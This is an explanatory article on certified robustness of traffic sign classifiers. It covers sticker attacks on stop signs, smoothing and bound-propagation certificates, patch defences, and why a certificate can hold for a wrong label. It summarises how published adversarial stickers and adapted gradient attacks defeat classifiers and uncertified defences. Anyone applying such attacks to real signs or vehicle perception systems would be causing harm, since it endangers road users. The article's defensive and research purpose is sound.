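# Certified robustness and physical attacks on traffic signs: why a certificate can be issued for the wrong label, and what certificates can support

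## What a robustness certificate promises about a traffic sign

Research on certified robustness proves limits on how much a neural network's output can change when someone tampers with its input. For an image classifier, a program that picks one label from a fixed list for each picture, a robustness certificate guarantees that the label for one given image stays the same under every change in a stated set. Researchers began to look for such proofs because small, deliberate alterations can make a network mislabel a picture that a person would read correctly. Traffic signs are a natural test case because an attacker who cannot get at a car's computer can still get at the sign. The certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct, so a car can misread a doctored sign and compute a valid certificate for the wrong label.

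### From the camera to a label

Traffic sign recognition means finding the signs along a road and identifying them. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also includes interpreting them as constraints on driving. The standard design uses two neural networks. A camera behind the windshield captures video frames, and the first network, the detector, draws a box around anything in each frame that looks like a sign. Software cuts out the contents of the box (the crop), scales the crop to a fixed size and passes it to the second network, the classifier, which returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 80". *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) describes such a system, in which the detector YOLOv8s finds the signs and a compact classifier sorts the crops into 35 classes. Other designs use one network for both tasks.

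A commercial system adds other steps to these. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the chip maker Qualcomm. Its detector combines the camera image with laser range measurements, partly because a sign 200 metres away may fill only 10 by 10 pixels. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, and another classifier estimates whether each sign is readable, whether it is partly hidden and whether it matters for the road ahead, before the planning software uses it. Some cars only show the result as a symbol on the driver's display, while more automated ones may react by themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of windshield cameras for sign recognition at 13 of the 15 best-selling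 car brands in the United States.

Research on certificates concentrates on one link in this chain, the classifier that labels a cropped image. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a widely used source of test images. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists it as having 51,839 images in 43 classes. The signs in GTSRB are already cropped, so any result on it assumes that the detector located the sign correctly.

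### Stickers on a stop sign

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Formally, if x is an image with true label y, the altered image x′ is close to x by some measure of distance, and the classifier gives x′ a label other than y. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The early examples were digital files with faint changes spread over the whole picture. Such changes are hard to use on real signs because a camera may not register them, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker has no control over the background behind the sign.

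Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, overcame these obstacles by computing a pattern that changes only the sign's surface. Their algorithm takes photographs of a sign at many distances, angles and light levels, adds synthetic variants, and searches for one pattern that pushes the classifier towards the chosen wrong label on average over all the images. A mask confines the pattern to certain areas, and a penalty discourages unprintable colours. To place the mask, they first computed a pattern over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, then recomputed it for stickers at the spots where it had concentrated. The result was a set of black and white stickers that a passer-by could take for graffiti.

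They attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN, trained on 17 kinds of American sign, labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German benchmark with American stop signs replacing the German ones, reached 95.7%. For the stationary tests, they photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the approach with a smartphone on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at no more than 20 miles an hour, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an altered image as a success only if the classifier had labelled the clean sign correctly under matching conditions, to exclude errors that distance or angle would have caused without the sticker. The table gives the share of stop-sign images that received the attackers' target label.

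| Classifier | Alteration | Label wanted | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Printed poster covering the sign | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-style stickers | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | – |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract stickers | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The stickers failed to make GTSRB-CNN predict the target label at three of the 15 positions, but at one of those three it still misclassified the sign as "keep right".

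The conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the architecture and weights of both networks, the test road was straight, and they cropped every image by hand. When they tried the abstract stickers again with partly random crops, the intended label came up less often, in 70% of images for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, but some wrong label still came up in 90% and 100% respectively. Careful cropping therefore helped them choose which wrong label appeared, but they hardly needed it to cause an error. They did not attack detectors in that work, but *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, a later poster by the same group, reports making a detector miss a stop sign altogether. Production cars have proved harder to attack. When Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial models, the attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 test combinations.

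### Why testing was not enough

By 2018, attempts to counter such attacks by hardening the classifier and testing it with further attacks had a poor record. Most attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and use it to adjust the image step by step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without certificates from a single conference and found that seven depended on disrupting the gradient calculation. A defence could do this by passing the image through a filter that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as normal but computed the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged, an approximation close enough for the attack to work. Attacks adapted in this way defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh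 in part, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers had set. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, held up better, but still left the classifier with only 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

No finite number of failed attacks can show that a classifier is robust, because an attacker needs only one that works. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that if a classifier has only passed tests, the most one can usually say is that a specific attack found no way to change its prediction. A proof of robustness would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

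### The promise, part by part

Let F be the defended classifier, x one image, and A(x) the threat model, meaning the set of altered versions of x that one assumes the attacker can produce. A robustness certificate for x is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for all x′ in A(x).

Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues point out in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* that the difficulty lies in "for all". There are more than 10^180 ways to colour a patch of just five by five pixels, too many to check one at a time. Designers of certified defences instead build F so that a manageable calculation can check the whole set at once. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and masking defences classify copies with regions blanked out. In both cases F is the complete procedure, including the votes or masks. The base classifier, which is the ordinary network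 inside F, has no certificate of its own.

The proof concerns one image. A car approaching a stop sign takes many pictures of it, no two with the same pixel values. A certificate for one picture does not carry over to the next, let alone to the physical sign.

The certificate also covers only one set of changed images, A(x). This set might contain every image whose difference from x, measured over all pixels by a norm (a mathematical measure of size), stays under a limit. Or it might contain every image that differs from x only inside one contiguous patch, where the attacker may set each pixel freely. A proof for the norm-bounded set does not cover a bold black and white sticker that exceeds the limit.

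Finally, the proof shows only that the label stays constant. The right-hand side is F(x), whatever label the classifier gives, and the true label appears nowhere. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Every image then gets a certificate, even though most of the labels are wrong. If a car's classifier always returned "speed limit 80", every stop sign would get a valid certificate for that label.

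Xiang and colleagues set a more ambitious goal, F(x′) = O(x) for all x′ in A(x), where O(x) is the correct label. Since the attacker may do nothing, A(x) includes x itself, so their condition holds exactly when F labels x correctly and gives every x′ in A(x) that same label. Analyzing F alone cannot show that the label is correct, because that requires knowing what the sign is.

A missing certificate is ambiguous too when the method is conservative, since the image may be fragile or safe. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether any alteration within the set changes the label, from conservative ones, which sometimes fail to certify an image even though no such alteration exists. At the time of their paper, exact methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks.

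### Certified accuracy

A certified defence can be scored on a test set because the correct label of each image is known. Certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies for a stated threat model. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, for changes with an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) below 0.5. The same classifier labelled 67% of the images correctly when no certificate was required. The 18-point gap is the share of images that it labelled correctly but did not certify at that size. For changes of up to 3.0, the best classifier they found had 12% certified accuracy and 44% ordinary accuracy. The measure is still in use, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) defines its complement,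 certified test error, which it estimates from each image's certificate because a direct calculation is too hard.

Certified accuracy does not distinguish certified mistakes from uncertified ones, a difference that matters on the road. In the ImageNet example, the classifier gave a wrong label, or none, for the other 33% of images, and some of the wrong labels may have had certificates. Two classifiers with equal certified accuracy can therefore differ widely in how often they certify a mistake.

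### Test images and camera images

When a test image x is clean and the classifier is known to label it correctly, a certificate guarantees that the classifier will still return the right label after any change an attacker makes within A(x). In a moving car, the camera delivers an unlabelled image z, and somebody may already have tampered with the sign in it. A deployment-time certificate, which is computed on z, proves only that F is constant on A(z).

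The certificate for z can still support a conclusion about a clean image x if we assume that z arose from x by a change within the threat model. For norm-bounded changes and for patches, the relation is symmetric, so if z lies in A(x), then x lies in A(z). The certificate for z then guarantees that F(z) = F(x), the label that the car would have produced without the attack. But the certificate can't show whether the attacker kept to the threat model, and the label is right only if the classifier would have classified x correctly.

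Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, deliberately altered images by more than the certified limit, but smoothly enough to look natural, and obtained wrong labels with certificates attached. They note that the certificates were still technically correct, but warn against relying on them as evidence of a correct label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, conclude more generally that certificates cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, because both can be certified. This problem is easy to miss in many academic tests because the experimenter already knows the true label.

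In their 2025 paper, Cullen and colleagues also worry that people who hear "certified" may expect general security and neglect other precautions. With cars, the word can also cause confusion with legal certification, in which an authority, or in some countries the manufacturer, declares that a vehicle meets the applicable requirements. A robustness certificate is the output of a calculation about one image, not an approval of the car.

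A mis-certification is a certificate issued for a wrong label, and it can arise in three ways. The attacker may have changed the image in a way that the threat model does not include, so the proof holds around the altered image but does not cover the clean one. The classifier may have misread the clean image, in which case the proof shows only that the error is stable. Or the computation may be unsound, so the program issues a certificate even though some change within the threat model alters the label.

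## Certificates for small changes spread over the whole image

Most certificates for image classifiers assume an attacker who may alter every pixel, as long as the size of the change stays under a limit. Each colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 to 1 in the calculations below. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest shift in any one of these numbers. A limit on the L2 norm allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. Bound propagation and randomized smoothing are both widely used to prove robustness to such changes, the first usually with an L-infinity limit and the second with an L2 limit. Both can give a valid proof for a photograph of a stop sign, but the changes they can cover are much smaller than the change made by an ordinary sticker.

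### Pushing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with a range of values and computes, layer by layer, bounds on the scores the network could produce. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules for computing these bounds. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs lie within a half-width r of their midpoints μ, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks then set negative results to zero. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of each range gives the new range.

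A toy network shows how this works. It has two input pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The score for "stop" is h₁ + h₂, the score for "speed limit" is h₁ − h₂, and the classifier picks the label with the higher score. The table gives the range of each quantity when an attacker may shift both pixels by up to 0.1 or up to 0.2.

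| Quantity | Clean value | Shifts up to 0.1 | Shifts up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Score for "stop" | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Score for "speed limit" | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

For shifts of up to 0.1, the lowest possible score for "stop" is 1.2 and the highest for "speed limit" is 1.0, so the label cannot change, barring rounding errors. On a test image, the program compares the lowest score of the true class with the highest score of every other class. On a camera image, it has to use the predicted class instead.

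For shifts of up to 0.2 the two ranges overlap, so the method gives no certificate, even though no such shift can change the label. The score for "stop" can fall to 0.8 only if h₁ is 0.7, and the score for "speed limit" can reach 1.4 only if h₁ is 1.5, but h₁ cannot have both values at once. Computing a separate range for each score leaves out this constraint. Subtracting one score from the other before putting in the ranges keeps it. The difference is 2h₂, which is at least 0.2, so "stop" always scores higher. Gowal and colleagues use this shortcut for the last layer of their networks. It doesn't prevent the same loss of information in earlier layers, and on a network trained in the ordinary way the final ranges can still be too wide to prove anything.

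To fix this, they trained the network to keep the ranges narrow. The training penalized errors on both the normal scores and the worst-case scores, in which the true class has its lowest possible score and every other class has its highest. The permitted shift started at zero and grew during training. Calculating the ranges takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a certified accuracy of about 32% for shifts of up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it gave about 6% for shifts of a single step. These results were strong in 2018 but have since been surpassed. The paper also shows why a proof is worth having. A gradient attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to make a small network misclassify a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search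 found a change of the same permitted size that made the network classify it as a two.

According to a 2025 position paper by Cullen and colleagues, methods that propagate bounds need special training, suit only some network designs, and take too much time and memory for complex networks or large images. Smoothing avoids most of these restrictions because it only requires changes before the network's first layer and after its last.

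### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes copies of the image and adds separate Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give a noisy copy.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. When the change is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't shift very much. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far it can shift. Suppose the winning label has a share p of the vote, with p above one half. Among all base classifiers that would produce this share, the one most vulnerable to δ divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share after the attack is

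Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the change, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, a share of 0.84 gives a radius of 0.25, a share of 0.977 gives 0.5, and a share of 0.9987 gives 0.75, so each further increase of 0.25 requires a vote much closer to unanimous. The result assumes nothing about the base classifier. No larger radius can be certified from the same information, because for any change larger than R, some base classifier fits the observed share but has a smoothed label that changes.

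Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' standard procedure, the program uses 100 noisy copies of the image to pick a candidate label, then counts the votes for that label among 100,000 fresh copies. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains. Otherwise it puts the bound into the formula for R. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the label, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.57. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a risk that interval bounds do not have if they are computed without rounding errors.

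The number of copies also caps the radius. If all n copies agree and the permitted error rate is α, the lower bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 that is about 0.99993, so

R ≈ 3.8σ,

or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. This cap applies even to a base classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 1.09.

Increasing σ raises the cap in proportion, but the base classifier then has to recognize signs through heavier noise, which ordinary networks do badly. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that a standard ImageNet network with smoothing had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5, and 33% with a noise-removing network in front of it. Cohen and colleagues instead trained the base classifier on noisy images. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*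 (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also obtain a large radius for a wrong label.

All these copies take time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.5 kilometres in that time. A prediction without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing still typically needs tens of thousands of runs per image. They replace most of this sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, and report speedups of up to 494 times on two small embedded computers. Speed may therefore become a smaller obstacle than the size of the changes that a certificate can cover.

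### A sticker measured against the radius

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) presents randomized smoothing as one of two effective defences, alongside adversarial training. For stickers, though, the formula for the radius gives grounds for doubt. Take a cropped sign of 32 by 32 pixels with a sticker that covers 5 by 5 of them, about 2.4% of the picture. The sticker changes 75 numbers. If it shifts each of them by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change is

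0.5 × √75 ≈ 4.3.

That is four and a half times 0.95, the largest radius available at σ = 0.25 with 100,000 copies. This radius covers a shift of 0.5 in all three colours of one pixel, but not of two. A shift of 0.5 is moderate, and a black sticker on a white letter could shift the values by nearly 1, which would roughly double the norm.

Extra sampling cannot close this gap. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 4.3 would take more than 10^67 noisy copies, all given the same label. With 100,000 copies, σ = 1 allows a radius of only 3.8. Reaching 4.3 would require noise with a standard deviation σ of about 1.14, which is larger than the whole range from black to white. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested smoothing on American signs and found that it labelled 98% of clean images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 88% at σ =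 1.

If σ stays the same, the gap between the sticker's norm and the largest available radius grows with image size. On a crop of 128 by 128 pixels, the same sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes 1,200 numbers, so its norm rises to 17.3, about 18 times the largest available radius. This happens because the norm grows in proportion to the image's side length, while the formula for R does not include image size.

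Cohen and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and argued that σ can rise with resolution. Averaging each block of four by four pixels shrinks the large crop to the small one and cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier that works at σ = 0.25 on the small crop should therefore work at σ = 1 on the large one. The radius then rises to 3.8, but the sticker, at 17.3, is again four and a half times as large. By this argument, higher resolution at best leaves the ratio unchanged.

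In practice, higher resolution may not even increase the certified radius. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared the radii of images of different sizes while keeping the noise level σ fixed. Larger versions of the same CIFAR-10 pictures had larger radii, but ImageNet pictures, with about 49 times as many numbers, did not have substantially larger radii than CIFAR-10 pictures. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually use high resolution for tasks that can't be done at low resolution. That may well apply to signs, since a "60" and an "80" differ only in details that averaging pixels could destroy.

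Using the L-infinity norm doesn't solve the problem either. The sticker has an L-infinity norm of 0.5 at any resolution, about 16 times the 8/255 that Gowal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. If a designer raised the limit to 0.5 for every pixel, an attacker could turn any image into a uniform mid-grey, because every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. Every certified image would then need the same label as the grey image, so the classifier could never certify a stop sign and a speed limit sign with different labels.

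Smoothing is weaker still under this norm. Dividing an L2 radius by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the L-infinity limit. A radius of 0.95 becomes about 4/255 on a 32 by 32 crop and less than a single brightness step on a 224 by 224 image. Kumar and colleagues prove that replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution cannot remove this dependence on image size if the noise is independent and identically distributed across the image and the certificate uses only the probabilities of the top two labels.

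### An early test on stop signs

A sticker outside the certified radius may not fool the smoothed classifier, and Wu and colleagues tested how often it does. They used 40 stop signs from LISA, a collection of American road signs, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels, and a network with the LISA-CNN design that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked. They added the stickers digitally, in the same positions as in that attack, and adjusted the pattern for up to 1,000 steps, stopping if the network gave any wrong label. Their attacker didn't have to deal with printing or viewing angles, so the test was somewhat harder on the defences than a real sticker would be.

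They compared an undefended network with three defences, but did not use any of the defences to issue certificates. The first was randomized smoothing. The second was curriculum adversarial training, which trains the network on norm-bounded attacks of increasing size. The third was their own proposal, adversarial training on images in which the attacker fills a small rectangle with any pattern. The table gives results for the best version of each defence. "All signs, clean" refers to a validation set of 1,148 images. The other columns show how many of the 40 stop signs the network labelled correctly after a given number of attack steps.

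| Defence | All signs, clean | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69% | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 96.95% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.22% | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Training on rectangles | 92.51% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |

Smoothing clearly helped, but more than a third of the attacked signs still got a wrong label. Smoothing's results varied between runs, so the figures are averages over five random seeds.

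These percentages measure only accuracy. Wu and colleagues took a majority vote over 1,000 noisy copies of each image and reported no certified radii. At an error rate of 0.001, even a unanimous vote of that size would certify a radius of at most 0.62. That is too small to cover the change made by even a modest sticker, so smoothing sometimes kept the right label, but without a certificate that covered the attack.

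The same paper tested smoothing on face recognition, against patterned eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of a 224 by 224 image. A shift of 0.5 across such frames would have an L2 norm of about 49. Accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and was often close to zero under strong ones. These results fit the arithmetic for larger images, but the task and the network also differed.

Wu and colleagues considered whether the defences did poorly because norm-bounded attacks are too hard to train against or because they are the wrong model of a sticker. To test this, they attacked each defence with the kind of change it was built for, using the full set of signs. Against L2 changes of size 0.5, smoothing at σ = 0.25 kept 89% accuracy, compared with 62% for the undefended network. Against L-infinity changes of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network kept 87%, compared with 25%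 for the undefended network. They concluded that norm-bounded attacks were the wrong model of a sticker.

I would not rely much on that comparison alone, because the test images differ as well as the attacks, and the result depends on the attack's strength. Against L2 changes of size 3, the same smoothed classifier scored 15%, well below its score against the stickers. The rectangle defence is better evidence. It also uses adversarial training, but with a different assumption about what the attacker can do. It classified 90.5% of the attacked stop signs correctly, compared with 42.5% for curriculum training, but lost about six points of accuracy on clean signs.

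The experiment dates from 2019 and does not show how well today's smoothed classifiers would do. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) later found that a single black or white rectangle, in the same place on Street View images of a stop, a yield and a merge sign, could make LISA-CNN misclassify them. Lin and colleagues report their improved certificates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and results on such general photographs do not carry over directly to road signs. An updated experiment would test current smoothing methods against stickers and report each sign's certified radius next to its label.

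Training on rectangles gave no guarantee, and Wu and colleagues left open whether anyone could certify a classifier against an attacker who controls a rectangle of the image.

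## Certificates against a single sticker

The patch threat model suits stickers better than a norm limit does, because it restricts where the change is and leaves its strength free. The patch is usually a square of limited size. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 32 by 32 crop falls within the threat model whether it shifts those pixels by 0.5 or by 1. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) presented the first certificate against such an attacker, answering the question that Wu and colleagues had left open.

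They began by breaking two defences that came without proofs. One dampens parts of the image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do inside an adversarial patch. Its accuracy on ImageNet pictures with a 42 by 42 pixel patch was 78%, but fell to 14% when the attack accounted for the dampening. The other defence blanks out regions with an unusually strong influence on the classifier's error. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 13% when the attack accounted for the blanking.

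Their own defence extends interval bound propagation. For one position of the patch, every pixel inside it gets the full range from 0 to 1 and every pixel outside keeps its exact value. The program propagates these ranges through the network, then repeats the calculation for every other position. A 5 by 5 patch has 784 possible positions on a 32 by 32 image. The image gets a certificate only if the resulting bounds guarantee that the true label has the highest score at every position. The certificate also covers a patch of any other shape that fits inside the square.

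On CIFAR-10 this gave a certified accuracy of 30.3%, and the network labelled only 47.8% of the clean images correctly. Training it on all patch positions would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues used a few positions at a time. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Later defences mostly dropped interval bounds and instead limited how much of the calculation the patch can affect.

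### Voting over small parts of the image

A patch cannot affect a prediction made only from pixels outside it. Levine and Feizi built a classifier on this principle in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). Their method, derandomized smoothing, shows the base classifier one narrow column of the image at a time and blanks out the rest. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 such columns, because a column that runs over the right edge continues at the left. The base classifier's label for each column counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction.

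If the columns are s pixels wide, a patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 of them. In each of those columns the attacker may be able to take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The label therefore cannot change if

lead > 2(m + s − 1).

A lead of exactly this size can end in a tie. The program breaks ties by the order of the labels in its list, so this lead is enough for some labels but not for others.

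For a patch 5 pixels wide and columns 4 pixels wide, the patch touches 8 columns and the lead has to exceed 16. Suppose 25 columns vote for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit 80". The lead is 18, so "stop" still wins by 17 to 15 if the attacker turns 8 votes. If the vote is 23 to 9, the lead is only 14, and turning 8 votes would make it 15 to 17, so the program can't issue a certificate. The attacker may be unable to turn all 8 votes in practice, but a certificate has to hold even if all 8 turn.

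Derandomized smoothing counts every vote instead of estimating the result from a sample, so its certificate is exact. This takes 32 runs of the network per CIFAR-10 image. With 5 by 5 patches, it reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, with 42 by 42 patches, certified accuracy was only 13.9% and clean accuracy only 44.6%.

Doubling the number of touched votes is too pessimistic when the winner did not already hold all of them. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, give an example in which the winner leads by five votes and the patch can touch three. The simple rule gives no certificate, because twice three is more than five. But the winner leads by four votes outside the patch's reach and by one inside it. Even if all three votes inside go to the rival, the winner still leads by one,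 so the prediction can be certified. Counting this way raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points with almost no extra computation.

Their defence, BagCert, also avoids separate runs for each part of the image. Each output of its network depends on a small window of pixels, 7 by 7 in the best version for CIFAR-10, so a single run produces all the votes. BagCert reached 60% certified accuracy and 86% clean accuracy.

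Metzen and Yatsura also found that the certified accuracy of column voting depends heavily on the patch's shape. A horizontal strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has about the same area as a 5 by 5 square, but it touches 27 of the 32 columns. The lead would have to exceed 54 votes, which is impossible if each column has only one. In their tests, such strips reduced the certified accuracy of column voting to almost zero, while BagCert kept at least 40% for every shape they tried. A strip of tape across a sign is no harder to apply than a square sticker, so the patch's shape would be an important omission from a certificate that specifies only its area.

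More generally, voting over small parts reduces accuracy because each vote uses little information. In their survey of 17 patch defences, Xiang and colleagues reported that such classifiers were about 50% to 70% accurate on clean ImageNet pictures, while undefended networks were more than 80% accurate. Neither Levine and Feizi nor Metzen and Yatsura tested road signs. Speed limit signs would probably be difficult, since a column four pixels wide through a "60" may look much like one through an "80".

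### Hiding the sticker with masks

Masking defences hide only a small part of the image from the classifier. If a blank square covers the sticker completely, no pixel that the attacker chose reaches the network. But the defender doesn't know where the sticker is, so has to try many positions. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a method for finding the trustworthy answer among the results.

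PatchCleanser starts with a set of masks placed so that at least one hides the patch entirely, wherever it is. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence that builds on it, restates the rule for their size. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. With p = 5 and s = 5, the minimum is 9 pixels. A 9-pixel mask that starts at pixel 10 reaches pixel 18 and hides any patch that starts between pixels 10 and 14. The next mask starts at pixel 15 and hides any patch that starts between pixels 15 and 19. Six mask positions along each side cover a 32 by 32 pixel image, for a total of 36 masks.

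In the first round, the program classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all 36 copies get the same label, the program returns that label and stops. This usually happens on a clean image if the network can recognize the object with a small part missing.

Suppose someone has put a sticker on a stop sign. Only one of the 36 masks may hide it completely, so 35 copies might be labelled "speed limit 80" and one "stop". Because a majority vote would then give the wrong answer, PatchCleanser runs a second round on every copy that disagrees with the majority, adding each mask of the set in turn as a second mask. If the first mask already hides the sticker, the second only hides a little more of a clean sign, and the label should stay "stop". If a disagreeing copy keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

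The certification rule requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are

36 × 37 / 2 = 666

such predictions. If all of them are correct, PatchCleanser returns the correct label for the clean image and for every version of it with a patch of the assumed size. This is certified recovery, a guarantee that the defence returns the label it gives the clean image, despite a patch.

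Let x be a clean image that satisfies the rule, y its true label, x′ the same image with a patch, and M the mask that hides the patch. The two images differ only under M, so they are identical once M is applied. The network therefore labels x′ as y under M alone and under M together with any second mask.

If all the masked copies of x′ get the same label in the first round, that label is y, because the copy under M gets y. If the copies disagree, some mask N may give a wrong label. When the second round adds M to N, M covers the patch and the network outputs y, because N with M is one of the 666 pairs it labelled correctly on the clean image. This change of label makes N fail the test, so no wrong label can pass the second round.

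The program returns y whether or not y is the majority label. If y is not the majority label, the copy under M goes into the second round, keeps its label under every second mask, and passes. If y is the majority label, all the disagreeing copies have wrong labels and fail, so the program returns the majority label, y.

The argument holds for any network, and however the attacker chose the pixels, as long as one mask hides everything the attacker changed. Several stickers in different places could prevent that. The argument also starts from a clean image with a known label, which is why Xiang and colleagues do not aim to guarantee PatchCleanser's result for individual images in the wild.

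On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% and a clean accuracy of 83.9% for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. BagCert had a certified accuracy of 22.9% for patches of about the same relative size. Some of that difference comes from PatchCleanser's stronger networks, which it can use because masking works with any classifier.

### Raising an alarm instead

A simpler approach uses the masks only to detect attacks. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues trace it to Minority Reports, the first certified defence based on masking. The program runs the first round and returns the label if the masked copies agree. Otherwise it raises an alarm. A clean image is certified if every one-mask prediction on it gives the correct label.

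This gives certified detection, a guarantee that no patch can give a certified image a wrong label without raising a warning. One mask hides the patch, so at least one masked copy of the attacked image still gets the correct label. If any other copy gets a wrong label, the copies disagree, which triggers the warning. With 36 masks, the check takes 36 predictions instead of 666. Every image that PatchCleanser certifies for recovery also passes this check, because the 36 predictions are among the 666.

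The guarantee covers only clean images that satisfy the rule. If a clean image of a sign fails the rule, a sticker may cause all the copies to get the same wrong label, and the attack would go undetected.

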